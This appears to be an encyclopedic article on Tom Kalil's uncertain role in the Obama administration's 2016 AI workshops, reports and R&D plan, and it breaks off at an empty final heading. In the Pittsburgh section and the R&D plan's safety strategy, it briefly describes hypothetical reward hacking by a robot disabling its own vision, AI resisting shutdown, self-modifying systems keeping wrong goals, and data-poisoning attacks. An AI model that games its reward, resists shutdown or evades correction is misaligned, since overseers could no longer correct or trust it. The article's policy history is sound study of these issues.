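# Tom Kalil and the Obama administration's 2016 work on artificial intelligence

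## Who Tom Kalil is and what part he had in the 2016 AI work

Thomas Kalil (born 1963) is an American science and technology policy specialist who worked in the White House for sixteen years, under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. Throughout Obama's presidency he was a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. In 2016 OSTP held public workshops on artificial intelligence between May and July and issued a Request for Information, a set of questions that anyone could answer. On 12 October the administration released a policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and a companion plan for federal AI research.

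The public documents name many of the people who did this work, but they don't mention any task that Kalil carried out. Given his rank, he may still have been involved.

### OSTP and the NSTC

Congress established OSTP in 1976. John Holdren, its director under Obama, was also the president's science adviser. The office helps the president with policy and budget questions that involve science, and its director manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate their research. The council worked through five committees, each with subcommittees and working groups, according to its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It formally published both October documents.

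Neither body has its own research budget. The government put about $1.1 billion into unclassified AI research and development in 2015, through agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation, which controlled the money. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) therefore did not set research agendas for individual agencies, as Bryan Biegel and James Kurose wrote in its cover letter. They wrote that each agency would keep following its own mission and budget, and would coordinate with the others so that the whole portfolio fitted the plan.

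OSTP works mostly by persuasion. *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, an interview with Kalil in Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, describes the office's power as mainly advisory. But its staff are close to the president. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, a podcast interview from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that they could persuade the president to ask for more money for a field, or work with Congress on a law. They could also look for steps that agencies already had the legal authority to take, and use the president's name to bring together companies, universities and foundations.

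Kalil said that some agencies took a signed presidential order seriously, while others did the least they thought they could get away with. He came to think that announcing a policy was perhaps a third of the work. He was also wary of a routine that OSTP staff fell into, in which someone interested in a research area organizes workshops, drafts a report, gets the agencies to clear it and posts it online. He told Statecraft that this might have some value, but that a report does not solve a problem by itself. He was speaking of OSTP in general and did not mention AI, though his description closely fits the outward form of the 2016 work.

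### Career

Kalil studied political science and international economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 1987 he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign, and in 1992 people he had met there brought him to Little Rock to write position papers for Clinton. They then recommended him to Robert Rubin, the first head of the National Economic Council (NEC), a new White House body for coordinating economic policy. Kalil handled its technology portfolio, which in 1993 was mainly the early internet. According to the Ford School of Public Policy, his titles under Clinton were deputy assistant to the president for technology and economic policy and deputy director of the NEC. He spent the Bush years at the University of California, Berkeley, developing research programs that crossed departments. After the 2008 election he ran Obama's transition team for OSTP, and Holdren asked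 him to stay on. He was first deputy director for policy and then, by June 2015, deputy director for technology and innovation. He left government in 2017 to work for Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, where he became chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures. In May 2024 he founded Renaissance Philanthropy, which he runs.

### Influence without authority

Kalil had expected his OSTP job to be advising Holdren, who had never worked inside government. The job changed when he asked Holdren whether he could recruit people for projects that interested him. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had about 20 recruits at any one time, many of them in their twenties and thirties, each with a handful of projects. His favorite example is Maya Shankar, who had just finished postdoctoral work in decision neuroscience and wanted the United States to have something like Britain's Behavioural Insights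 Team, which applies psychology to public programs. She arrived with no money but went on to recruit 20 behavioral scientists into government and start 60 collaborations with agencies, and Obama signed an executive order to make the new team permanent. Kalil has said he is proudest of the team he built at OSTP.

Kalil describes the rest of the job as "influence without authority". The people whose agreement he needed did not report to him, so he had to build a coalition around each idea. He calls someone who does this a policy entrepreneur, meaning a person who finds or develops a policy idea and gets other people and institutions to carry it out. For example, scientists brought him the proposal that became the BRAIN Initiative, a federal program to develop tools for studying the brain. He asked other experts whether the time was right, then pushed the proposal through.

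Much of Kalil's technique was to save other people effort. If an agency had nobody to work on a project and no budget to hire, his team would offer to find someone for free, provided the agency supplied a desk and a phone. If he needed a cabinet secretary's support, he drafted the email and asked Holdren to send it. He also got a line into the State of the Union address by finding the speechwriter and asking.

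This kind of influence is rarely recorded under anyone's name, and Kalil did not much mind. His team's rule was to put getting something done ahead of claiming credit. An agency official who badly wanted to introduce the president at an event could do so. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that he had "a lower public profile" as a staffer who did not give speeches, so fewer people knew what he had done.

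Nearly all of this comes from what Kalil himself told sympathetic interviewers. Statecraft's editor, for example, credits him with the idea for the newsletter. These interviews are good evidence of how he saw the job, but weaker evidence of how much he contributed to any particular result.

### Earlier projects that bear on AI

Kalil's name appears on earlier federal work related to AI, and the best-documented case dates from June 2015, the year before the workshops. In *A Call for Nanotechnology-Inspired Grand Challenges* (Whitman and Kalil, 2015), Kalil and Lloyd Whitman, OSTP's assistant director for nanotechnology, asked the public to propose ambitious goals for research on materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a meter. Their examples included a computer chip that was 100 times faster and used less power, and a fourfold cut in the cost of making seawater drinkable.

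OSTP received more than 100 responses and chose a goal in computing. Whitman, Kalil and Randy Bryant, who oversaw information technology research at OSTP, announced it that October in the White House's *A Nanotechnology-Inspired Grand Challenge for Future Computing* (2015). They wanted a new type of computer that could learn from data, apply what it had learned to unfamiliar problems, and run as efficiently as the human brain, which uses less power than an incandescent bulb. They wrote that many experts expected physical limits to keep transistors from ever matching the brain in both problem-solving and power consumption. Researchers would therefore have to develop new devices and new computer architectures together, drawing on neuroscience, and this might take a decade or more.

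The project was still running during the AI work. On 29 July 2016, three weeks after the last AI workshop, the agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2016) released a white paper on their shared technical priorities for the challenge. Although this was a hardware program under the nanotechnology initiative, it shows that Kalil was publicly promoting a machine able to learn, among other things, shortly before OSTP's AI workshops began.

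His part in robotics is harder to judge. In *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*, written after he left office, Kalil (2017) looks back on his time under both presidents. He lists robotics and advanced materials among the "industries of the future" for which he and his colleagues launched major research initiatives, but this statement does not separate his contribution from theirs.

Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that, while working for Clinton, he got DARPA the legal authority to award prize money, which the agency later used for its races between driverless vehicles. By his account, Google's Larry Page was at the finish line when a team first won and promptly acquired that team, which led to both the company's X division and its driverless-car business, Waymo. That is a lot to attribute to one change in the law, and the later steps owe more to DARPA, the competitors and Google than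 to Kalil. The races did matter to the field, though, and the October report lists the cars' surprising success among the significant breakthroughs in AI's history.

### Who did the 2016 work

Ed Felten is the most visible of the OSTP staff who worked on AI in 2016. He was deputy US chief technology officer, and ExecutiveGov's *Ed Felten*, a trade-press item from that May, reports that he announced the workshops in a White House blog post. He co-chaired the NSTC's new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The subcommittee developed the October report and, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a high-performance computing group, drafted it between May and September. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the chief technology officer, was the subcommittee's executive secretary. She and Felten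 wrote the September post on the public's answers to the Request for Information.

Holdren and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the letter that opens the report. The only other person in the report's official lists is Afua Bruce, the NSTC's executive director.

A different group produced the R&D plan. An NSTC subcommittee on networking and information technology, co-chaired by Biegel and Kurose, assigned it to a task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm. Gregory Shannon was the only one of the task force's 13 named members from OSTP. Kalil is not among those members or the 17 other people named in the acknowledgments for helping to write, edit or review the document.

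Kalil is also not among the known speakers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Public Workshop on Safety and Control for AI* (2016), the program for the Pittsburgh event, lists Felten as giving the welcome for OSTP. The Computing Community Consortium reported the day after the Washington workshop that OSTP's keynote speaker there was Lynn Overmann, a senior policy adviser. Lyons gave Federal News Network (2016) a comment on government use of AI that October, a week after the report came out.

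Felten was Smith's deputy and Lyons was Smith's adviser, so their titles suggest that the two people who did most of the visible work belonged to the chief technology officer's staff, not to Kalil's technology and innovation division. This is weak evidence about Kalil's role, because his method was to work through people who did not report to him.

### The evidence for Kalil's own part

Kalil appears in the October report only as the author of a 2003 article, "A Broader Vision for Government Research". The report cites it to support the point that agencies charged with reducing poverty and increasing social mobility have little money or expertise for research. The Department of Labor, for instance, had a research budget of $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health, and this limited what the department could do with AI-based tutoring for workers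 without college degrees. Shortly afterwards, the report recommends that agencies explore setting up organizations modeled on DARPA.

This was a cause of Kalil's. Three years later he made much the same case to Wiblin and Harris, using the same example of a DARPA project for training Navy recruits. The footnote shows that his thinking reached the report, but not whether he was responsible for including it. He may have written the passage, or asked whoever had the draft to add it, as he did with speeches. Felten's subcommittee could also have cited a colleague's well-known article without any prompting. The Department of Education had been proposing a DARPA of its own since 2011, so by 2016 the idea had backers elsewhere in government.

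As deputy director for technology and innovation, Kalil almost certainly knew about a technology project of this size in his own office, and he would have had the standing to comment on drafts. The Hamilton Project's *Thomas Kalil*, a short biography, also lists him as a senior adviser to the NEC, which co-hosted the workshops in Seattle and New York. But the biography pairs that post with his earlier OSTP title, so he may no longer have held it in 2016. None of this is evidence that he planned a workshop or edited a draft.

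Kalil likes to give others credit, so the thin record of his part in the AI work could mean either that he played a large role quietly or that he had no role at all. One small piece of evidence points toward no role. When Wiblin asked him in 2019 for a big win from his career, Kalil talked about his recruits, nanotechnology, the BRAIN Initiative and prizes. He didn't mention the 2016 AI reports, even though the interview was for an audience that 80,000 Hours was actively encouraging to go into AI policy. People asked for highlights do leave things out, so this counts only slightly against a leading role.

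It is unknown whether Kalil helped start the AI effort, chose any of the people who ran it or changed the wording of either document. The full text of the October report gives him no task, and neither do the list of officials and contributors at the front of the R&D plan, the Pittsburgh program or the Washington keynotes. He could still have done unsigned work, since the October report thanks contributors from OSTP and other agencies without naming them and does not list the members of the NSTC's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the text before release. OSTP's drafts and emails from 2016 could answer these questions, and so might the case study that Linda Hill and Allison Wigen wrote about Kalil's job there.

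## The 2016 workshops and the report on the future of AI

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten announced that OSTP would co-host four public workshops on artificial intelligence and draw on them for a report later in the year. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprints his text at length. Felten wrote that breakthroughs in universities and companies had brought money and momentum to the field after years of slow progress. AI could still do only narrow tasks, but he expected it to help doctors find patterns in medical data, teachers adapt lessons to each student, and cars drive themselves. He also warned that it would eliminate some jobs, and that AI systems could behave unexpectedly as people came to rely on them.

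Much of the announcement concerned the government's own use of AI. The NSTC subcommittee that Felten co-chaired would hold its first meeting the following week and would encourage agencies to try AI in public services, including social welfare and criminal justice.

### The workshops

The law workshop took place in Seattle on 24 May. Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists computer scientists such as Oren Etzioni and Pedro Domingos alongside legal scholars such as Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin. Conn's *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (2016), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Etzioni opened by arguing that there was ample time to deal with general AI later. He wanted the government to work on jobs and privacy first. When an audience member questioned him, he added that people would see more unexpected behavior as software grew more complex.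 Domingos said that learning systems often fail in ways that people do not, which makes their behavior outside the laboratory hard to predict.

In Washington on 7 June, researchers described AI projects for the public good, such as planning patrols against poachers and tracking animals through tourists' photographs. Stephen Smith was developing traffic lights that anticipate traffic, and his group had forgotten about pedestrians in an early version. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Conn afterwards that bird watchers go where they expect birds and police patrol where they expect criminals, so the data from both are biased. Algorithms can model and correct for such a bias unless it is extreme.

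The last workshop, in New York on 7 July, covered the social and economic effects of AI over the next five to ten years. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said there that his biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it. He thought productivity would not rise much without faster innovation.

Felten had announced four workshops, but the National Science and Technology Council counted five in its October report. The additional one was a session on AI that OSTP and Stanford University held on 23 June at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit in Palo Alto. OSTP still referred to four workshops in a notice published on 27 June, so it may have added Palo Alto to the series later. More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

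### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh workshop, on 28 June, was the one most concerned with AI safety research. Its organizer, William Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon University, told Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, that engineers had a chance to build safety into AI while its methods were still forming. One example was a car that needs a human to take over while it is driving through a construction zone on a rainy night. The organizers also asked how a system could stay safe when it kept learning, or when it interacted with other systems that were also learning.

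The university held a separate technical session the day before. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, among that day's speakers. He and five colleagues had just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which explains five problems through the example of a cleaning robot:

- The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect).
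- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should throw out candy wrappers but keep stray phones, even though it cannot ask the owner about every object (scalable oversight).
- It should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- Habits that it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

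The October report quotes this list in full. It also says Amodei spoke at the workshop itself, though the university lists him only for the day before.

The speakers on 28 June included John Launchbury of DARPA, Jason Matheny of the intelligence agencies' research arm and Andy Grotto of the National Security Council. Panels covered algorithms, mathematical models and safety engineering. One attendee, who was worried about long-term risks from AI, published notes on both days. According to these notes, most talks were about checking that current systems work reliably, and several speakers feared that an accident would turn the public against AI. Grotto compared this to Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops. When a panel discussed what government should do, nobody was willing to say that it should regulate the design of AI systems.

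The attendee was surprised that almost nobody took the long-term problem of controlling advanced AI seriously, and thought that the participants did not know the arguments, but later admitted to not having asked any of them directly what they knew. Three speakers did raise the subject, though at the university's technical session and not at the workshop that the White House co-hosted. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that scientists would have to engage with concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute explained how a small error in a system's values could lead to a very bad outcome. Amodei described the long-term danger as an extreme form of accident risk. He thought it too early to work on directly and said that the best preparation was to make current systems safe.

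According to the same notes, Felten had the idea for the Pittsburgh event a year earlier. This is secondhand, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence about who started any part of the AI work, and it doesn't involve Kalil.

### The Request for Information

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the Federal Register on 27 June, with public responses due by 22 July. It listed eleven topics and limited responses to 2,000 words. Four topics matched those of the workshops, and most of the others were about research, training and data.

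The tenth topic was whether incentive prizes and similar mechanisms could speed up useful applications of AI, "such as accelerated training for low and moderate income workers". Kalil had long been interested in both prizes and AI-based training. The notice also directed questions to Terah Lyons at a mailbox named "Tech_Innovation", which resembles the name of Kalil's division. This suggests that the division had some part in the request, though other OSTP staff may also have used the mailbox.

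OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies, and Felten and Lyons (2016) released them on 6 September. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term risks from AI, published extracts on safety in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on systems that learn what their users value. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to AI safety, proposed four research topics, including how to build a system that does not resist being switched off. By contrast, the US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept out of policy discussions.

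In its response, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took a view between these positions. It said most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but it called research on safer methods urgent. It also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

### What the October report advised

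The report, released on 12 October, made 23 recommendations. The National Science and Technology Council expected the private sector to be "the main engine of progress on AI". Government would convene public discussion, monitor safety and fairness, adapt regulations, fund basic research, help train workers and use AI in its own services. Much of the advice was correspondingly mild. The report encouraged institutions to "examine whether and how" they could use AI responsibly, and asked agencies to release more data for training AI systems. One of the firmer recommendations was that the government finish developing a single policy on autonomous weapons. The American Action Forum, a think tank, wanted the report to cover entrepreneurship more fully.

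The report's discussion of regulation relied heavily on the responses to OSTP's request. Most commenters who addressed the question thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise at that time, and that agencies could adapt their existing rules. The council itself advised officials to consider which risks AI would reduce in a product as well as which it would increase, and then to check whether existing rules already covered them. If new rules would raise costs or slow useful inventions, it advised officials to look for cheaper ones that were just as safe.

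The report's main example was transport. American drivers had about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so to be as safe, a self-driving car had to handle very rare situations correctly. Developers needed data on such situations, but the car industry, unlike the airlines, had no system for sharing reports of near misses. The report therefore asked the Department of Transportation to work with companies on sharing data. It also described a new rule for small drones as a first step. Licensed operators could fly them by day, within sight and no higher than 400 feet, but not over people. The government planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated.

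This approach works best when a product already has a regulator. It is less useful for a general-purpose model that can both write software and give medical advice, and federal policy in late 2026 is largely about such models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, consistent with the 2016 advice, but the bills in Congress depart from it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

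### Fairness, safety and the workforce

The report's discussion of fairness begins with courts, where some judges were using software to predict whether a defendant would offend again. The news organization ProPublica had published evidence that one such tool gave racially biased scores. The National Science and Technology Council stressed that unprejudiced developers can still produce a biased system, and borrowed an example from the researcher Moritz Hardt in which a company trains a model to spot false names. The model may learn to suspect first names that appear only once, since people who invent names often choose fanciful ones. But a small ethnic group with its own naming customs will have many names that appear once, so the model will wrongly reject more of its members. This can happen even if the data represent the population perfectly.

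The report recommended that federal agencies that use AI in important decisions about individuals test it for accuracy and fairness, and that agencies that fund such systems in states and cities make sure the results are "sufficiently transparent". Bill Hibbard, who had argued since 2002 for democratic control of AI, thought this far too little. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he argued that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He objected that the report compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. In his view, this underestimate explained the weak advice on transparency. He accepted that openness could help people build harmful AI, and proposed that governments look for powerful AI systems as they already look for nuclear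 weapons.

To make AI safer, the council wanted it to become a mature branch of engineering. Bridges and aircraft are reliable partly because their builders have established theory and formal training, while machine learning still depended heavily on intuition and trial and error. In the report, the council asked AI researchers and safety engineers to close this gap together, but it proposed no safety standard or deadline. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had gone further in its response and asked for funding for AI safety engineering.

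The workforce recommendations were to study how to train more AI specialists from more varied backgrounds, and to teach ethics, security and safety in computer science courses. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984, and under 14 percent of participants at a leading AI conference in 2015.

### The forecast about general AI

The letter that opens the report calls it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years. The National Science and Technology Council gave several reasons:

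- Decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. Each application seemed to need its own methods, and researchers at the workshops saw no clear path.
- AI had a history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat humans at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years.
- Most private-sector experts, by the council's account, expected general AI to be at least decades away.

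Other evidence in the same report makes "very unlikely" look too strong even for 2016. The report cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. A footnote adds that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip. By December the administration had softened its wording to "unlikely" without explaining why.

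The forecast supported the council's conclusion that concern about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The council argued that the best policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, and fund some research on the longer term. This is close to what Amodei had said in Pittsburgh. The argument is reasonable if general AI is decades away, because there is time to change course, but much weaker if general AI might come sooner. One of the bills that Transformer describes would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which is hard to justify by the ordinary risks of 2016.

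Still, MIRI called the result "very promising", because the report acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. That advice appears in the discussion of general AI, and none of the 23 numbered recommendations mentions superintelligence. Under three of them, the government would watch for AI milestones at home and abroad, and companies would tell it when one was near. President Obama similarly told *Wired* that fall that he saw "some prudence" in having benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, perhaps over three to five decades.

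Researchers at the workshops had suggested what the milestones might be. One was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. Another was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. AI has passed both milestones. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed OpenAI's general-purpose models designing new proteins, with some help from the specialized biology models that usually do this work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI.

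A third suggestion was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person, but robotics has advanced more slowly. In November 2026 Robohub noted that a new report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study, still listed AI with a physical body among the open grand challenges. The forecast runs until 2036 and could still prove literally correct, but its main technical reason, that narrow methods would not generalize, was wrong.

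### The December report on automation and jobs

The October report left AI's economic effects to a second study, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which followed on 20 December. It predicted that AI would raise productivity and probably wages, but also that some workers would lose their jobs and inequality would grow unless policy changed.

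Estimates of the share of jobs threatened by automation over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent, largely because researchers used different methods. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked experts which whole occupations machines could take over, and arrived at 47 percent. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks within each job. Since most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate, they found only 9 percent at risk of disappearing completely.

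Both methods suggested that automation would hurt low-paid and less-educated workers most. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40. These figures are based on Frey and Osborne's method, so they may be too high. But the OECD researchers found a similar pattern by education. They estimated that 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with about 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

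The most detailed estimate was for driving. The council's economists listed about 3.7 million driving jobs and judged what share of each kind self-driving vehicles might replace or substantially change. They estimated 80 to 100 percent for heavy-truck jobs, but only 30 to 40 percent for school bus jobs because someone would still have to look after the children. The total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, not counting any new jobs, and the economists warned that the change might take decades.

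The Executive Office of the President recommended investing in AI, improving education and training, and strengthening support for people who lose their jobs, including better unemployment insurance and a new wage insurance program. Such support mattered because workers displaced in past layoffs were often still earning at least 10 percent less a decade later. Yet the United States spent only 0.1 percent of its national income on retraining and job-search programs, while other OECD members averaged 0.6 percent. Most of the proposals needed money or new laws, and the administration had only a month left in office.

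## The National AI R&amp;D Strategic Plan

The R&D plan came out on the same day as the October report and had a narrower purpose. On 15 June 2016, the subcommittee that Felten co-chaired asked the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, to set priorities for government-funded AI research. Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny's task force had less than four months to write the plan. It left rules for using AI and the technology's effects on jobs to other documents.

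### Why government should pay

Companies were already investing heavily in AI, and the National Science and Technology Council expected them to invest more. It argued for public funding on the grounds that companies pay for research they can profit from, which leaves out some valuable research.

Some research takes too long to become profitable for companies to fund it. According to the council, the foundations of deep learning and the World Wide Web date from the 1960s, and both needed more than 30 years of further research. Other research helps so many people that no single firm could charge them all. If a company discovers why a learning algorithm works so well, for example, its competitors can read the result and use it too. Economists call such knowledge a public good, and markets tend to produce too little of it. The council also wanted public money for uses of AI with no large consumer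 market, such as criminal justice and social welfare.

Siri is the plan's best example of how public research can develop an idea until a business will take it over, though one success is little evidence of how often that happens. DARPA paid for research on an assistant that could learn from experience and take spoken instructions, first for military users. The agency then encouraged the researchers to commercialize it, and they founded Siri Inc. in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010.

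Kalil had helped make the same case for nanotechnology. He told Wiblin and Harris that he worked on the speech in which Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Clinton said the government had to be involved because some of the initiative's goals might take 20 years.

The weakness of the R&D plan's argument is that the council never estimated what companies were spending on any of the topics it listed. It also misjudged at least one of them, general AI, which it put among the long-term goals that needed sustained support, noting that most researchers thought it decades away. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) included BERT and GPT-4, which Google and OpenAI had built, among its examples of progress toward general-purpose AI.

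The $1.1 billion in federal spending for 2015 covers unclassified work on "AI-related technologies", but the council did not break the figure down by agency or explain which technologies it counted. By 2019 an interagency working group was responsible for reporting AI research spending every year in a supplement to the president's budget. A higher total in those reports could reflect a broader definition of AI as well as more research, so the totals alone are not a reliable measure of growth since 2015.

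### The strategies

The plan has seven strategies, in no order of priority. Strategy 1 is long-term research on AI itself, including robots, computer chips and general AI. One problem was how to make systems learn from fewer examples. A master of the board game Go may have played only a few thousand games, but the program AlphaGo played as many in training as a person could in hundreds of years.

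Strategy 2 is about AI that works with people. In a 2016 contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the best AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a pathologist 3.5 percent. Combining their judgments lowered the rate to 0.5 percent. To get such results more widely, researchers would have to design systems that people trust neither too much nor too little, and that interrupt users only when necessary.

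Strategy 3 covers ethics and law. Ethical principles are usually vague and sometimes conflict, which makes them hard to turn into software. One proposal was to build a second program that only judges whether the main system's actions are legal and ethical.

Strategy 5 is to create shared data for training and testing AI. The council worried that progress would suffer if only a few organizations held the best data. But removing names from medical or financial records does not always protect the people in them, so researchers needed safer ways to share such data.

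Strategy 6 is to develop standards and benchmarks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had been testing face recognition programs on common sets of photographs since 1993, and the council thought this had greatly improved the technology. Most areas of AI had nothing similar.

Strategy 7 concerns the supply of AI researchers. Newspapers and magazines were reporting a shortage, but no official figures showed how many researchers the country had or would need.

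### Safety and security

Strategy 4 is the part of the plan closest to AI safety research. The council called the lack of methods for making AI safe and predictable "a critical gap" and gave four reasons why the problem is hard:

- A system may face situations that its designers never considered and could not have tested.
- If it keeps learning after release, its later behavior may be difficult to predict.
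- Its programmed goal may differ from what the programmer meant, because human goals are hard to translate into instructions.
- Its safety may depend on how people respond to it, and people vary.

The council's first research problem was how to build systems that can explain their answers. A doctor needs to know why a system recommends a treatment, but deep learning gives few clues. Older methods such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, can be followed step by step but are generally less accurate.

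The plan also called for better verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its formal specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. If its specification were to see no mess, the robot would pass verification but fail validation, because its owner wanted a clean room.

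The council suggested that systems running for long periods might need to diagnose and repair themselves, since designers cannot foresee everything. NASA already had software that learned from data to spot anomalies in spacecraft. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version on a military transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times as much through cheaper maintenance and fewer delays. But normal behavior is much harder to define for a system meant to solve new problems than for an aircraft valve, whose normal state is well understood.

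Deliberate attacks were another concern. An attacker might corrupt the data from which a system learns, or wear a prosthetic that fools face recognition.

The final topic was "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Value alignment means making a system's goals match people's. The council wrote that AI might eventually improve itself repeatedly by rewriting its own software. It proposed research on systems that check whether they still follow their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during testing, methods for inferring what users value, and values that a system provably cannot change when it modifies itself.

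These ideas take up only one paragraph, but they are more specific than the October report's advice to fund some long-term research. The council said that programmers may give a system the wrong goal, but it did not discuss the danger of a system that reliably preserves a wrong goal. People would therefore need to be able to correct the values that the system itself could not change. Nick Bostrom's proposal to OSTP, for research on systems that do not resist being switched off, comes closer to addressing this problem.

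### Recommendations and omissions

The plan ends by recommending that agencies work through NITRD on a framework for coordinating their AI research, and that NITRD study the research workforce. NITRD had no group devoted to AI, so the council suggested that it consider forming one. The council also said that new funding programs might be needed.

The plan has no budget or deadlines, makes no agency responsible for any strategy, and includes no criteria for judging success. An official with money for one project could not use it to decide whether explainable AI mattered more than better robots. A program manager could cite the plan when asking for funds, but nobody was held accountable for ignoring it.

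### The updates of 2019 and 2023

Donald Trump's administration kept the plan. It ordered an update in August 2018 and received nearly 50 public responses. No respondent asked it to remove a strategy. In the June 2019 version, the National Science and Technology Council reprinted the original seven strategies and put new material in shaded boxes above them. It also added an eighth, on partnerships with companies, universities and others outside the federal government. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology policy adviser, wrote in the cover letter that federal research should not needlessly duplicate what industry was doing.

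The paragraph on self-improving AI remained unchanged. The new safety material described attacks that researchers had come to understand better since 2016: altered inputs that cause a system to make mistakes, corrupted data that distort what it learns, and techniques that extract private information from it. The council admitted that solutions "remain elusive". It also asked for ways to contain AI that would keep up with its growing abilities.

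The council's list of recent federal work on safety consisted of three research programs at DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm to defend AI against attacks, guidance on self-driving vehicles, and a general Pentagon commitment to ethics and safety. None of it specifically addressed the long-term problems in the 2016 text, so keeping the paragraph did not necessarily mean that anyone was funding research on them.

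The Trump administration built the coordinating structure that the 2016 plan recommended. A committee of agency heads set direction, Felten's old subcommittee maintained the plan, and a working group of program managers and technical experts coordinated the research. An executive order in February 2019 told agencies that fund research to consider AI a priority in their budgets, but did not specify an amount. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* documents what agencies did in these years. It cannot show how much difference the plan made, because the plan's strategies were broad enough to cover almost any AI project an agency might have funded anyway.

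Congress gave the effort a basis in law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created an office within OSTP to coordinate federal AI activities. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the office also helps advance the plan's priorities.

Joe Biden's administration published the next update in May 2023. Most of the more than 60 responses to its request for comment dealt with ethics or safety. The council wrote that to benefit from AI, the country "must first work to manage its risks." The update kept all eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also included a section, missing from the 2016 version, on evaluating how agencies carried out the plan and the 2020 act.

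The research topics changed more than the list of strategies. The council now wanted research on the false statements and harmful biases that generative AI produces, and on training models across many devices without collecting everyone's data in one place. It reorganized the safety strategy under two headings, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". Long-term safety and value alignment no longer had its own heading, though the plan may still have covered the subject.

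### The 2025 rewrite

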